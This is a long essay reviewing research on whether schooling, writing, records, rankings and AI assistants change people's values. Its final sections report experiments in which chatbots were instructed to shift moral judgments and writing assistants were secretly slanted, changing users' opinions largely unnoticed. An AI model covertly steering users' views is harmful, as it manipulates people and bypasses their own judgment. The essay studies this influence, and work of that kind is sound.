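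Arold, Woessmann and Zierow (2024), in *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, used surveys of up to 58,000 adults to compare people who started school before and after the reform in one state with people of the same ages in states that made no change at that time. This comparison allows for lasting differences between states and for the general decline of religion. The reform did not change how many years people spent at school or which qualification they left with, so any effect on religion is unlikely to come from better reading or arithmetic.

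People who started school after the reform were less religious as adults, by 7% of a standard deviation. The share who called themselves rather or very religious was 2.9 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, against an average of 52.4%. They were also less likely to belong to a church, attended less often and may also have prayed less. When Arold and colleagues randomly reassigned the reform dates among the states, just under one in ten of these reshuffles produced as large a fall in religiosity. That is only moderate support, though combining all the religious measures gives a clearer result.

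The reform had no detectable effect on trust, returning favours, volunteering, interest in politics or voting. Judging by these surveys, people became less religious without becoming less cooperative. The ethics course also taught pupils how to behave towards others, so the reform replaced one kind of moral instruction with another and can't show what would happen if schools gave none. In an earlier version of their paper, Arold and colleagues reported that the reform also led to more equal gender roles and fewer marriages, but they later dropped these findings as too imprecise.

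Even here, the estimate combines the effect of taking a different class with other influences. About a fifth of West German pupils now take ethics or a similar subject, and probably fewer did at first. But religious education also changed once pupils had an alternative. Bavaria's 1967 Catholic curriculum did not mention any non-Christian religion, while the 1979 version had a section on them. Pupils who stayed in religion classes also saw classmates opt out, which may have made being non-religious seem normal.

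Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new textbooks province by province to change pupils' views. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed 2,000 students at Peking University, who could all read the textbooks they had been given, and compared those who had used the new ones with those who had not. According to a summary of the study quoted by the economist Chris Blattman, the new curriculum changed views on democracy and political participation, increased trust in government officials and made students more sceptical of free markets.

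Arold and colleagues offer a way to compare the two reforms. They calculate that, of the people who would otherwise have been at least rather religious, 6% were not, as a result of the reform they studied. Among those who would otherwise have been very religious, the figure was 20%. Both figures fall within the range that Cantoni and colleagues found for various political attitudes in China. So a new curriculum can change the attitudes of a noticeable minority, while most people keep the attitudes they would have had anyway.

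The Chinese evidence on behaviour was mixed, however. Students at the country's most famous university had studied the textbooks for a highly competitive entrance exam, and some may have repeated the answers they had learned when they were surveyed. Trust in officials and doubts about markets may also be beliefs about what works rather than values, since a student can change her mind about how to achieve prosperity while caring about it as much as ever. Her view of democracy is closer to a value if she thinks people ought to have a say in how they are governed, whatever the results.

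If the students' values did change, the government had chosen the direction, so the change was not value drift. In Germany, the churches themselves had pressed for a compulsory alternative to religion classes, so that students who skipped religion would no longer get free time. Church membership later fell, a side effect the churches presumably did not want.

An AI assistant also provides both a tool and content. When a developer retrains the model, the tool may stay much the same while its advice and opinions change. If some users received the new version months before others, researchers could compare the two groups as Cantoni and colleagues compared Chinese provinces.

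### How much credit the skills deserve

These studies measured the effect of staying in school longer, not of learning to read or count. Nearly all the 14-year-olds whom Quebec kept in school could already do both, and so could Kenyan girls in the sixth grade. For pupils like these, another year brings harder mathematics, more history and science, and more time with classmates. The results fit the Vai comparison, in which schooling affected reasoning in ways that the script alone did not.

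The case that lesson content changed values is much stronger than the case that basic skills did, because in Germany and China the content changed while the basic skills stayed the same. But the German result can't simply be subtracted from the Canadian one to find what the skills contributed, because the Canadian figure is for one more year of school and the German one is for a change of subject lasting up to a whole school career. The outcomes also differ, since the Canadian study measured religious affiliation and the German study mainly measured how religious people considered themselves to be.

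Schooling may also weaken religious ties by raising income. Earlier research cited by Hungerman found that the Canadian laws had large effects on lifetime earnings and on the jobs people did. Someone who earns more and moves to a city may drift away from a church for reasons that have little to do with what they learned in class.

Values can affect income, so adjusting for income would not settle the matter. After the German reform, people earned about 5% more (an imprecise estimate) and worked slightly longer hours, despite having no more schooling than before. Arold and colleagues suggest that these people may have become more materialistic, spent less time on religious activities, or had more reason to work once they no longer paid church tax. If so, holding income constant would remove part of the change the analysis was meant to explain.

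Delayed marriage probably matters less, at least in Kenya. The scholarship programme had no significant effect on when girls married or how many children they had, so later marriage is unlikely to explain why they were less accepting of beatings. However, only about a fifth of them had married by the time of the interviews, and a small delay would have been hard to detect. In Germany, people had 0.09 fewer children on average after the reform, but their new attitudes or longer working hours may have caused this.

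The influence of classmates is hard to separate from the other effects of these programmes. The German reform let pupils see others opt out of religion, and the Kenyan scholarship changed whole classrooms. The Quebec calculation assumed that the law had no effect on the 80 pupils who would have stayed anyway. If those pupils changed because they now shared a classroom with the other 20, the effect on the 20 is smaller than five points.

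The skills themselves therefore plausibly explain part of the change, but their share has not been measured. The best evidence for them is the Kenyan finding on beatings, because the schools' own conduct would have encouraged the opposite view and too few girls won the prize for it to explain the result. Even there, better reading may have mattered mainly because it led girls to newspapers, where they met other views of how husbands should behave. If so, the change required both the skill and the content, and it would be impossible to calculate how much each contributed.

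## The long historical record: writing, printing, ledgers and public numbers

Almost everyone in the schooling studies could already read, so those studies cannot show what happens to a society's values when it first acquires writing. Historians can compare the periods before and after, but ancient cities did not acquire writing at random, and most of what we know about old values comes from written records.

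### The literacy thesis

In the 1960s several scholars argued that writing had remade human thought. The psychologist David Olson calls this a "bold claim", since it attributes much of the cognitive and social change in history to changes in how people communicate. Its best-known statement is *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), by the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt. The paper begins with how people without writing remember the past. They pass on beliefs and values in conversation, and each generation keeps what it still needs and forgets the rest.

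The Gonja of northern Ghana had a story of this kind about the founder of their state. Around 1900 they said he had seven sons, one for each of the seven divisions whose chiefs took turns as ruler. Two divisions disappeared at about that time. Sixty years later, the Gonja said he had five sons. This could have happened without anyone lying, because people who tell a story to explain present arrangements tend to leave out details that no longer explain anything.

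Writing prevents people from quietly adjusting their account of the past to fit the present. The Tiv of Nigeria used long genealogies in court to settle what one man owed another, and they revised these genealogies, without realising it, to fit changes in who lived with whom. British administrators wrote the genealogies down so that later officials could consult them. Forty years later, the Tiv said that the lists were wrong, while the officials, who were also unaware of the revisions, took them for statements of fact.

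Goody and Watt think the Greeks ran into the same problem on a larger scale. The Greeks wrote down Homer's poems between about 750 and 650 BC, and later readers could compare passages and find contradictions. Around 540 BC the philosopher Xenophanes rejected Homer's gods because they did things that people consider disgraceful, and proposed a supreme god unlike mortals. Goody and Watt trace critical history and formal logic to this new scepticism. They also connect writing with individualism. A literate culture contains far more ideas than anyone can absorb, so each reader has to choose among them, and keeping a diary encourages people to think of their lives as their own.

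Xenophanes condemned the gods by a standard that people already applied to one another. A fixed text made it harder to overlook how badly the gods met that standard, but his complaint doesn't show that writing changed his values. The claim about individualism comes closer to describing a change in values. If readers came to respect people for making up their own minds, whereas their grandparents had respected fidelity to tradition, their view of what was admirable had changed.

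In *Preface to Plato* (1963), the classicist Eric Havelock argued that Greeks had learned how to live by reciting poetry and identifying with its heroes, and that writing let them stand back and ask what justice is in general. Walter Ong, in *Writing Restructures Thought*, adds that a spoken word is an event that is over as soon as the speaker finishes, whereas letters make it look like a thing, which people can examine for as long as they like.

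Plato had mixed feelings about writing. Besides the complaint about memory, his *Phaedrus* objects that a written text cannot answer questions or choose its readers, and that people who read a great deal without a teacher will seem wise without being so. The last objection concerns values, because it is about who deserves respect for their wisdom. A chatbot can answer questions, so that objection does not apply to it, but its users can still seem wiser than they are.

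### What people use writing for

Goody and Watt were more careful than their reputation suggests. They rejected the idea that literate and non-literate people have different kinds of mind. They also pointed out that when the alphabet spread in Greece, trade was reviving, iron was coming into wider use, papyrus was making writing cheaper, and no strong central government controlled the cities. They doubted the evidence would ever show how far the alphabet caused the new ideas and how far it merely made them possible.

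Goody and Watt even gave a reason to expect writing to have little effect on most people's values. In literate societies people still learn their values mainly by talking to family and friends, and they can easily avoid books, unlike a shepherd on an Icelandic farm, who had to spend his evenings listening to whatever literature the farmer liked. Goody and Watt partly blamed the distance between school and home for the disappointment of reformers such as James Mill, who had expected reason to prevail once everyone could read.

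The anthropologist Ruth Finnegan, who had recorded storytelling among the Limba of Sierra Leone, objected that people without writing also compose original literature and reflect critically on their own customs. In *Literacy and Orality* (1988) she argued that most societies mix speech and writing in ways that a simple contrast between the two misses. Brian Street, in *Literacy in Theory and Practice* (1984), criticised the view, which he called the "autonomous" model, that literacy has the same effects everywhere. In an Iranian village in the 1970s, he found that men who had learned to read at a Koranic school had adapted the skill to keeping accounts in the fruit trade. The Vai also fit Street's view well, because their script improved only the particular skills they used it for.

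Goody's later work gives some support to these critics. According to New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, he thought that literacy encouraged both criticism and orthodoxy. A written scripture lets one reader find contradictions and another punish any departure from the text. We can't predict which of these readers a society will come to admire just from knowing that it adopted writing.

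### Gods who arrive with the scribes

Even the order of events is hard to establish. A dispute about *moralising gods*, who punish people for wronging one another, shows why. According to the Big Gods hypothesis, belief in such gods helped large societies to form, because strangers who fear the same god can trust each other. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and his team tested this hypothesis in a 2019 paper in *Nature*. As LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* (2021) explains, they used Seshat, a database of 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. They concluded that moralising gods appear only after societies reach about a million people, too late to have helped them grow.

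*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that this conclusion depended on how the team had treated gaps in the record. The database listed the presence of moralising gods as unknown or suspected unknown for 490 of the 801 observations in the analysis (61%). The team had counted all 490 as cases where such gods were absent, and did not mention this in their paper. Only one of the twelve regions in the main tests had a known absence of moralising gods before their first recorded appearance.

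This matters because the gaps were mostly in small, early societies without writing, rather than spread at random. Suppose that half of all societies, whatever their size, believed in moralising gods, but only the large ones had anyone to write this down. Counting every unknown as an absence would make belief seem to rise from zero to half of societies as they grew, even though size had no effect. Something like this seems to have happened with Hawai'i. Reconstructions from ethnography suggest that Hawaiians believed in spirits who punished wrongdoing well before contact with Europeans, yet in the data their moralising gods first appear when Europeans arrive and record them.

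The original analysis found that societies became more complex faster in the seven centuries before moralising gods appeared than in the seven centuries after. When Beheim and colleagues dated each first appearance a century earlier, the result reversed. It was so sensitive to dating partly because in six of the twelve regions the gods arrived with conquerors or missionaries. For some conquered regions, the database also recorded the conquerors' whole population, so the figure jumped from a few thousand to about 20 million within a century. In the other six regions, growth before and after did not clearly differ.

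The mistake was easy to miss. Russell Gray, an evolutionary scientist who later co-wrote the critique, told Scientific American in 2019 that the paper had done "substantial damage to the big gods hypothesis". Whitehouse's team retracted the paper. In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022), they corrected the treatment of missing data, expanded the database and again concluded that the largest increases in complexity came before moralising gods.

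The team had also argued in 2019, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that writing came before moralising gods in nine of the twelve regions, by 400 years on average. If people had already believed in such gods, someone might have written about them in that time. This is some evidence that the gods came later, but it is weak because early scribes in places such as Mesopotamia mostly kept accounts, which are unlikely to mention what gods punish. The safest conclusion is that the order remains uncertain. Beheim and colleagues' estimate, that the gods emerged roughly a thousand years before they first appear in the data, is also extrapolated from the minority of cases with evidence.

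The first written mention of a value therefore gives only the latest date by which somebody held it. This is a problem for the literacy thesis too. Greeks may have doubted Homer's gods, or admired people who thought for themselves, long before anyone could write this down. And if societies without writing revise their past as readily as the Gonja did, their values may have changed many times without leaving a trace. Some changes that seem to follow writing may only be the first that anyone could notice, because they were written down.

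### Protestants and their Bibles

Better records survive from the age of printing, and those from Protestant Europe show that a value can spread a tool. Martin Luther wanted Christians to read the Bible for themselves, and in 1524 he urged German town councils to found schools. In *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009), the economists Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann studied late-nineteenth-century data from 452 Prussian counties. Protestant counties were more prosperous, which the sociologist Max Weber had attributed to a Protestant work ethic. Becker and Woessmann found that these counties were also more literate, and that the difference in literacy could account for most of the difference in prosperity.

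Protestant counties might have been richer or better schooled before the Reformation. To get around this, Becker and Woessmann used each county's distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught, since the Reformation spread outwards from there. If distance affected later schooling only by making a county more or less likely to become Protestant, differences in literacy that follow distance must be due to religion.

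That condition is doubtful. In *Weber Revisited* (2020), Felix Kersting, Iris Wohnsiedler and Nikolaus Wolf found that literacy, income and savings in Prussia differed between Germans and Poles, but not between Protestants and Catholics. Most Poles were Catholic, and many lived in the east of Prussia, far from Wittenberg. Kersting and colleagues suggest that discrimination against Poles explains the gap. If they are right, we can learn little from the Prussian figures about what Protestantism did for reading.

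Even if Becker and Woessmann are right, their study does not show that reading changed anyone's values. Protestant parents sent their children to school because they already thought that a Christian should know scripture. If literate counties turned out to be more devout, or more independent of priests, a historian would still have to work out how much of this came from reading and how much had led people to read.

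The evolutionary anthropologist Joseph Henrich opens *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020) with Protestant literacy and its effects on the brain, but his main explanation of Western individualism starts a thousand years earlier. The medieval Church banned marriage between cousins and other relatives, which Henrich believes broke up large kin groups and left people to choose their own spouses, partners and associations. (Goody had written about the same bans in 1983.) In his account, people were becoming individualists well before most of them could read, and Protestantism appealed to them partly because of that individualism.

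Henrich's evidence is mostly correlations between a region's past exposure to the Church and the attitudes of people who live there now. Regions with long exposure also differ in wealth, trade and government, and statistical controls can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. Even if the argument about marriage is wrong, the literacy thesis faces the same problem, because any earlier change that made people both more individualistic and keener to read would make reading look like the cause of their individualism.

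### Ledgers and trust

*Recordkeeping Alters Economic History by Promoting Reciprocity* (Basu and Dickhaut, 2009) used a laboratory *trust game* to test the effect of keeping records. In the game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Participants played repeatedly with different partners, which made it hard to remember who had behaved well. When they could keep records, they built up reputations, and dealing with strangers became much less risky.

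Basu, Kirk and Waymire (2009), in *Memory, transaction records, and The Wealth of Nations*, found anthropological evidence that societies which record transactions tend to have more trade between strangers and a finer division of labour. This association doesn't show that record-keeping caused either, since a society with more trade has more reason to keep records.

People may reciprocate more in the game without valuing reciprocity more. An investor with a notebook can avoid trustees who kept the money last time, so even a selfish trustee has a reason to return money. The grain lender's neighbours had the same reason to repay her on time once she could prove what they owed.

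A later experiment changed who played with whom and got the opposite result. *An experimental analysis of the effect of recordkeeping over direct reciprocity* describes a trust game with 64 undergraduates. Each exchange depended only on how two partners treated each other, so reputation with other players could not matter. Everyone first played without records. Then some participants could take notes and knew that their partners could too. In that group, investors sent less money than before and trustees returned less, while investors in the comparison group sent more.

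The researchers explain this as *crowding out*, in which an outside control weakens a person's own motive. A trustee who wanted to repay trust may take a partner's notebook as a sign that there is no trust to repay. The grain lender's cousin might feel the same when she opens the book in front of him. Records make it safer to begin a relationship with a stranger, but a friend may find them insulting.

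Crowding out could be the start of a change in values, if people who had repaid kindness for its own sake came to see repayment as settling an account. But the trustees may still have cared about trust and withheld money because they felt distrusted. A third round without notebooks would have helped to separate these explanations. If generosity returned at once, the participants had been responding to their circumstances, but if it stayed low even with new partners who had never taken notes, the records would have had a lasting effect.

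### Novels and sympathy

In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), the historian Lynn Hunt argues that eighteenth-century novels taught people to sympathise across social barriers. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) consists mostly of letters by a young servant whose master tries to seduce her. Readers who would hardly have noticed a real servant followed her thoughts for hundreds of pages and wept. Within a few decades, European governments were abolishing judicial torture, and revolutionaries in America and France were declaring that all men had rights. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes up Hunt's argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), where he considers the growth of reading a good candidate for a cause of these reforms, partly because it came before them.

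If Hunt and Pinker are right, readers' values did change, because readers came to care about the suffering of people they had ignored. But the main evidence is timing, and much else changed in those decades, including the essays and pamphlets people read against torture. Readers can also sympathize with a character without extending that sympathy to real people. In 1771 Thomas Jefferson recommended fiction as exercise for the moral feelings, yet he kept people in slavery all his adult life.

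In 2013 the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano seemed to provide experimental support in *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, published in *Science*. They reported five experiments comparing people who read a short passage of literary fiction with people who read popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing, depending on the experiment. Participants then took tests of how well they could tell what others think and feel. In the best-known test, they looked at photographs of eyes and chose the word that best described each person's state of mind. People who had read literary fiction did slightly better.

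The result did not hold up well. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues (2016) combined attempts by three research groups, with 792 participants, and found no benefit from reading a single literary passage. A large project led by Colin Camerer (2018), which repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, also failed to reproduce it. In Panero's study, people who recognised more authors' names, a sign of how much they had read over the years, did better on the eyes test. Years of reading may therefore improve people's understanding of others even if a single passage does not, but people who are already good at understanding others may also enjoy novels more.

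David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir (2018) pooled 14 experiments on fiction and found a small average improvement in social understanding. Even a large improvement would not establish Hunt's claim that novels widen sympathy, because someone who can tell from a stranger's eyes that she is frightened may want to comfort her or to cheat her. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure what readers do for people they had not cared about before, preferably after months of reading.

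### Public numbers

Reading and record-keeping might change values indirectly, in several ways. A published measure can change them more directly, because it shows people how well they are doing. The historian Theodore Porter explains in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) why institutions like such measures. A teacher's written comments on an essay make little sense to someone who knows neither the pupil nor the course, but anyone can compare two grades. Numbers are easy for strangers to compare because they leave out most of the detail.

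That omission can alter what counts as a fair share. *Value Capture* takes an example from Porter about land in England, which people once measured in *hides*. A hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller where the soil was rich. Suppose a family needs 40 acres in a river valley and 120 on a hillside. A king who gives each soldier one hide gives them all enough to live on. If he gives each soldier 80 acres, those in the valley get twice what they need, and those on the hillside get two-thirds of what they need. Only local people can say how big a hide is in a given place, but a clerk in the capital can keep track of acres. As government became more centralised, acres replaced hides.

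The king may still want every soldier to be able to feed a family. But the clerk's successor, who has only worked with acres, may think equal acres are equal shares, much as the grain lender's daughter might come to see the proportional split as fair.

Nguyen calls this *value capture*, and the couple with the step counters were an example. Using a number as a guide is not value capture, so a walker who counts steps to get healthier, and stops when her knees begin to hurt, has not been captured. Nguyen includes people who choose to be captured, such as those who buy a step counter because they know it will motivate them. Value capture is therefore broader than value drift, which nobody chooses.

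Nguyen's main example, the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a book by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. They conducted more than 200 interviews, according to the Russell Sage Foundation. Before the rankings, some law schools trained corporate lawyers, while others did academic research or served poor communities nearby, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. The magazine put every school on one list. Higher Ed Dive reports that scores on the Law School Admission Test made up 12.5% of a school's rank. The scores also influenced how other law schools rated it, and those ratings counted for another 25%.

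A hypothetical law school's mission is to train lawyers for the poor neighbourhoods around it. It has one place left and two applicants. One has an excellent test score and plans to join a large firm in another state. The other has a middling score and has spent five years helping tenants fight evictions. The mission favours the second applicant, but each such choice lowers the school's average score. If the school drops in the rankings, donations and applications will fall and it will be able to do less for anybody, so the dean reluctantly takes the first applicant.

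This pressure has affected how real schools spend money. The EDU Ledger's *Blacks, Hispanics Losing Out on LSAT-Based Financial Aid* reports that between 2004 and 2010 law schools shifted financial aid from students in need to those with high scores. According to Whitford, an American Bar Association task force found in 2015 that almost all of the recent increase in aid was going to applicants with high scores and grades.

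The dean's values may not have changed so far. Nguyen agrees that administrators may just be responding to bad incentives. The legal writer David Lat, interviewed in Bloomberg Government's *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings*, says that deans often dismiss the rankings but have to care about them because other people do. It would be clearer that values had changed if an admissions officer hired years later thought the applicant with the higher score was the better one and could not see what the old dean had regretted.

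Nguyen thinks the applicants themselves were captured. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among prospective students and concluded that most of them seemed to care about the rankings directly. These students assumed the point of applying was to get into the "best" school, and they judged which school was best by its rank.

The evidence is suggestive, but a student who wants a good job and knows that employers look at the rankings will behave in much the same way. The people who discuss rankings online are also probably more preoccupied with them than most applicants. Frye and Ryan point out that the rankings met a real need. As legal practice became more national, applicants had to compare schools on opposite sides of the country, and few had another way to do it.

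Nguyen's other example involves prestige but no money or other concrete reward. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. Its creators warned at length that one number could not capture this, but governments largely ignored the warning and worked hard to improve their rank. Even so, a minister can want the good headlines that come with a higher rank without believing that the index measures a good life.

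The law school rankings made a better test possible. According to TaxProf Blog, *U.S. News* changed its method so much between the 2022 and 2023 editions that the lists before and after are effectively separate. Researchers could have asked applicants in both years to choose between pairs of imaginary schools with the same job prospects, one ranked higher and the other better suited to what the applicant said she wanted to do. An applicant who used the list as information would have little reason to prefer the higher-ranked school, so one who preferred it in both years, despite the change in formula, would be valuing the rank itself.

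Asking applicants what they value would not be enough, because of what Nguyen calls *application capture*. A scholar may sincerely say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, while judging each of her articles by its citation count. Likewise, a student may still say she went to law school to help tenants, although she chose her school by its rank and now ranks her job offers by salary. She would answer a questionnaire about values the same way as before she applied.

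## Experiments with AI assistants: do they shift moral judgments and attitudes?

Researchers can randomly assign who uses an AI assistant and how it behaves, an experiment that historians cannot run on the alphabet in ancient Greece. Since 2023, several teams have done this and then asked participants about right and wrong, politics or their own priorities. The EEG study of ChatGPT users measured none of these.

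In some experiments, researchers instructed a chatbot to change people's minds. In others, the chatbot helped people write or think through a problem, and researchers looked for influence as a by-product. The first kind shows what an assistant could do if somebody used it to persuade, but only the second can show whether augmentation causes value drift.

### Twenty dilemmas with a principled chatbot

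In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as a rule against harming people, and the other reasoned about which outcome was best overall. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and then judged it again. The discussions averaged two or three exchanges. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas once more without a chatbot.

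The researchers scored the answers by *process dissociation*, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced in 2013. The question in every dilemma is whether a harmful act is appropriate. In ten of them the act does more good than harm, so judging by outcomes favours it while judging by rules forbids it. In the other ten a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both ways of judging reject it. For example, one dilemma might be whether a doctor may force a risky vaccine on people to stop a deadly plague, and another whether the doctor may do so to stop a mild cold.

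The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer in a proportion *U* of cases. In the remaining cases, a rule against harm makes the person refuse with probability *D*. People therefore refuse worthwhile harm at a rate of (1 − *U*) × *D*, and pointless harm at a rate of *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives *U*, and dividing the first rate by 1 − *U* then gives *D*.

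Suppose a woman refuses nine of the ten pointless harms and six of the ten worthwhile ones. Her *U* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her *D* is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. After talking to a chatbot, she refuses only three of the worthwhile harms. If she still refuses nine of the pointless ones, her *U* doubles to 0.6 and her *D* falls to 0.75, so she is mainly giving more weight to outcomes. If she now refuses only six of the pointless ones, her *U* is still 0.3 but her *D* falls by half to 0.43, so she minds harm less. She accepts seven of the worthwhile harms in both cases, so that count alone could not distinguish the two changes.

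Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and barely changed the other. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in respect for rules and by 0.98 in concern for outcomes. Two weeks later the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. The study had no group without a chatbot, but participants were randomly assigned to one of the two, so the chatbots very probably caused the differences.

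Lyu and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that the effect on respect for rules faded while the effect on concern for outcomes stayed stable. Over the two weeks, the score for respect for rules fell by 0.23 and the score for concern for outcomes fell by 0.16. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are too similar to show that one effect lasts longer.

### Changed values or remembered arguments

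The researchers think two weeks is long enough to limit the influence of memory, and they take the lasting differences as a sign that people had adopted the chatbot's principle as their own. But people had already discussed each of the dilemmas they were judging. Someone who remembers a good argument about the vaccine, or just remembers having said no, can repeat the answer without having changed how much weight they give to rules in general.

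They may also have learned what the questionnaire was about. In the study by Dias and colleagues, unschooled adults answered a syllogism as schooled people do once they understood what sort of question it was. Similarly, a person who has spent a session discussing dilemmas in terms of rules may treat the next set as questions about rules, and still decide real cases as before.

A person who remembers an argument may also have changed her values, since arguments sometimes change people's values. If she now cares more about outcomes, she should give them more weight even in a dilemma she has never discussed, whereas merely remembering an argument about vaccines will not help her decide whether to break a promise. To tell the difference, the researchers could have kept half of the dilemmas out of the discussions and compared the two halves at the end.

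In their second study, Lyu and colleagues did ask new questions. They randomly assigned 274 Americans to the rule-based chatbot, the outcome-based chatbot or no chatbot. After the dilemmas, everyone rated 11 proposed policies on a seven-point scale, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and a ban on most private gun ownership. They report that the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's respect for rules and so reduced their agreement with ten of the policies by 0.22 to 0.52 points. They suggest that people who respect rules more become warier of approving anything that might be wrong and so prefer to leave the law as it is. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

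These figures are indirect effects, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the chatbot's effect on respect for rules by the strength of the link between respect for rules and opinions on each policy. Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, but the link between respect for rules and policy opinions is only a correlation. Devout participants, for example, may respect moral rules more than others do and also oppose abortion. The calculation would then show a fall in support for abortion rights even if the conversations had changed nobody's opinion of abortion. Directly comparing the groups' average policy ratings would give better evidence.

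### Five minutes of persuasion

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, went further and instructed a chatbot to shift moral judgments in a particular direction. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. For each one, they rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. In four rounds the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to change the rating. In the other four it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven people rated everything again about two weeks later.

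The first rating determined the chatbot's aim. If it was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, for strictness. (For a rating of exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random.) These are the average ratings of the people who completed the follow-up:

| | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
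| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chat about a harmless topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and did not return, but regression to the mean would also have moved them that way. A student who would normally give the teacher with the ruler a 6 might give him an 8 on a bad day. Because 8 is above 5, the chatbot argues for leniency, and two weeks later she will probably give him a rating closer to 6, whatever the chatbot said.

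The average rating in the harmless chats could hold steady even if individual ratings regressed to the mean, because high first ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. In their supplement, Teng and colleagues therefore split these ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Neither group changed significantly within the session, while the ratings that the chatbot had argued about did. This makes it unlikely that regression explains the whole immediate effect, although the evidence for leniency was thin (p = 0.045). People could also remember the number they had given five minutes earlier, and a chat about cats gave them no reason to reconsider it. A neutral conversation about the teacher would have been a fairer comparison.

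The check gives less support for the results over the following two weeks. The high ratings from the harmless chats fell significantly, though nobody had argued for leniency, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the high ratings were moving toward the lowered ones. The relevant comparison is how far each set of ratings moved between the first session and the follow-up, but for the split ratings they report only the changes within the session and after it. The table also doesn't support their claim that the effect grew stronger, because the small further changes in the lowered ratings after the session were not significant.

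Participants also rated how severely each person deserved punishment, and the chatbot had little consistent effect on these ratings. Teng and colleagues point out that they had instructed it to target judgments of immorality, and that punishment is a separate judgment. Regression to the mean could also explain the result, because which way the chatbot pushed participants depended on their immorality rating, so regression should affect that rating more than the punishment rating.

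Even the immediate changes may not be changes in values. The descriptions were one sentence long, and the researchers told the chatbot to bring up pressures on the wrongdoer when arguing for leniency and irreversible harm when arguing for strictness. A student who comes to imagine an exhausted teacher with forty pupils may judge him less harshly by the same standard she held before, because she has filled in some facts, as the grain lender did from her book.

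Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that participants found the persuasive chatbot as likeable and convincing as the harmless one. This evidence is weak, because people can like someone they know is trying to change their mind.

### Writing help with a slant

An assistant can also influence people while helping them with a task. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other.

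The assistant affected what people wrote and, to a smaller extent, what they said they thought. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. Most people wrote most of their own sentences. Those who spent four to six minutes on the post still wrote more in line with the assistant than those without one, so haste does not explain the whole effect on the writing.

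Few people noticed the slant. Only 30% of those whose opinion the suggestions contradicted said they were unbalanced, and only 10% of those whose opinion they matched. Jakesch and colleagues call this *latent persuasion*. They suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so that someone who has just written three sentences praising social media concludes that she likes it.

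The researchers did not ask for people's opinions before the writing task, because people might then have felt bound to defend them. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, but without a first measurement nobody can tell whose opinions changed. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed this in a later study in *Science Advances* (2026). It consisted of two experiments with 2,582 people in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

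In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised tests in education, some with suggestions from an assistant that favoured such tests. Those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's opinion on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without it, and the list had a weaker effect than the suggestions. So the arguments alone probably do not explain the whole shift, although suggestions that keep appearing mid-sentence are also harder to ignore than a list.

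The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions. This group was self-selected, so it may have differed from the other users from the start. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably began further from the assistant's position, which makes their shift more striking.

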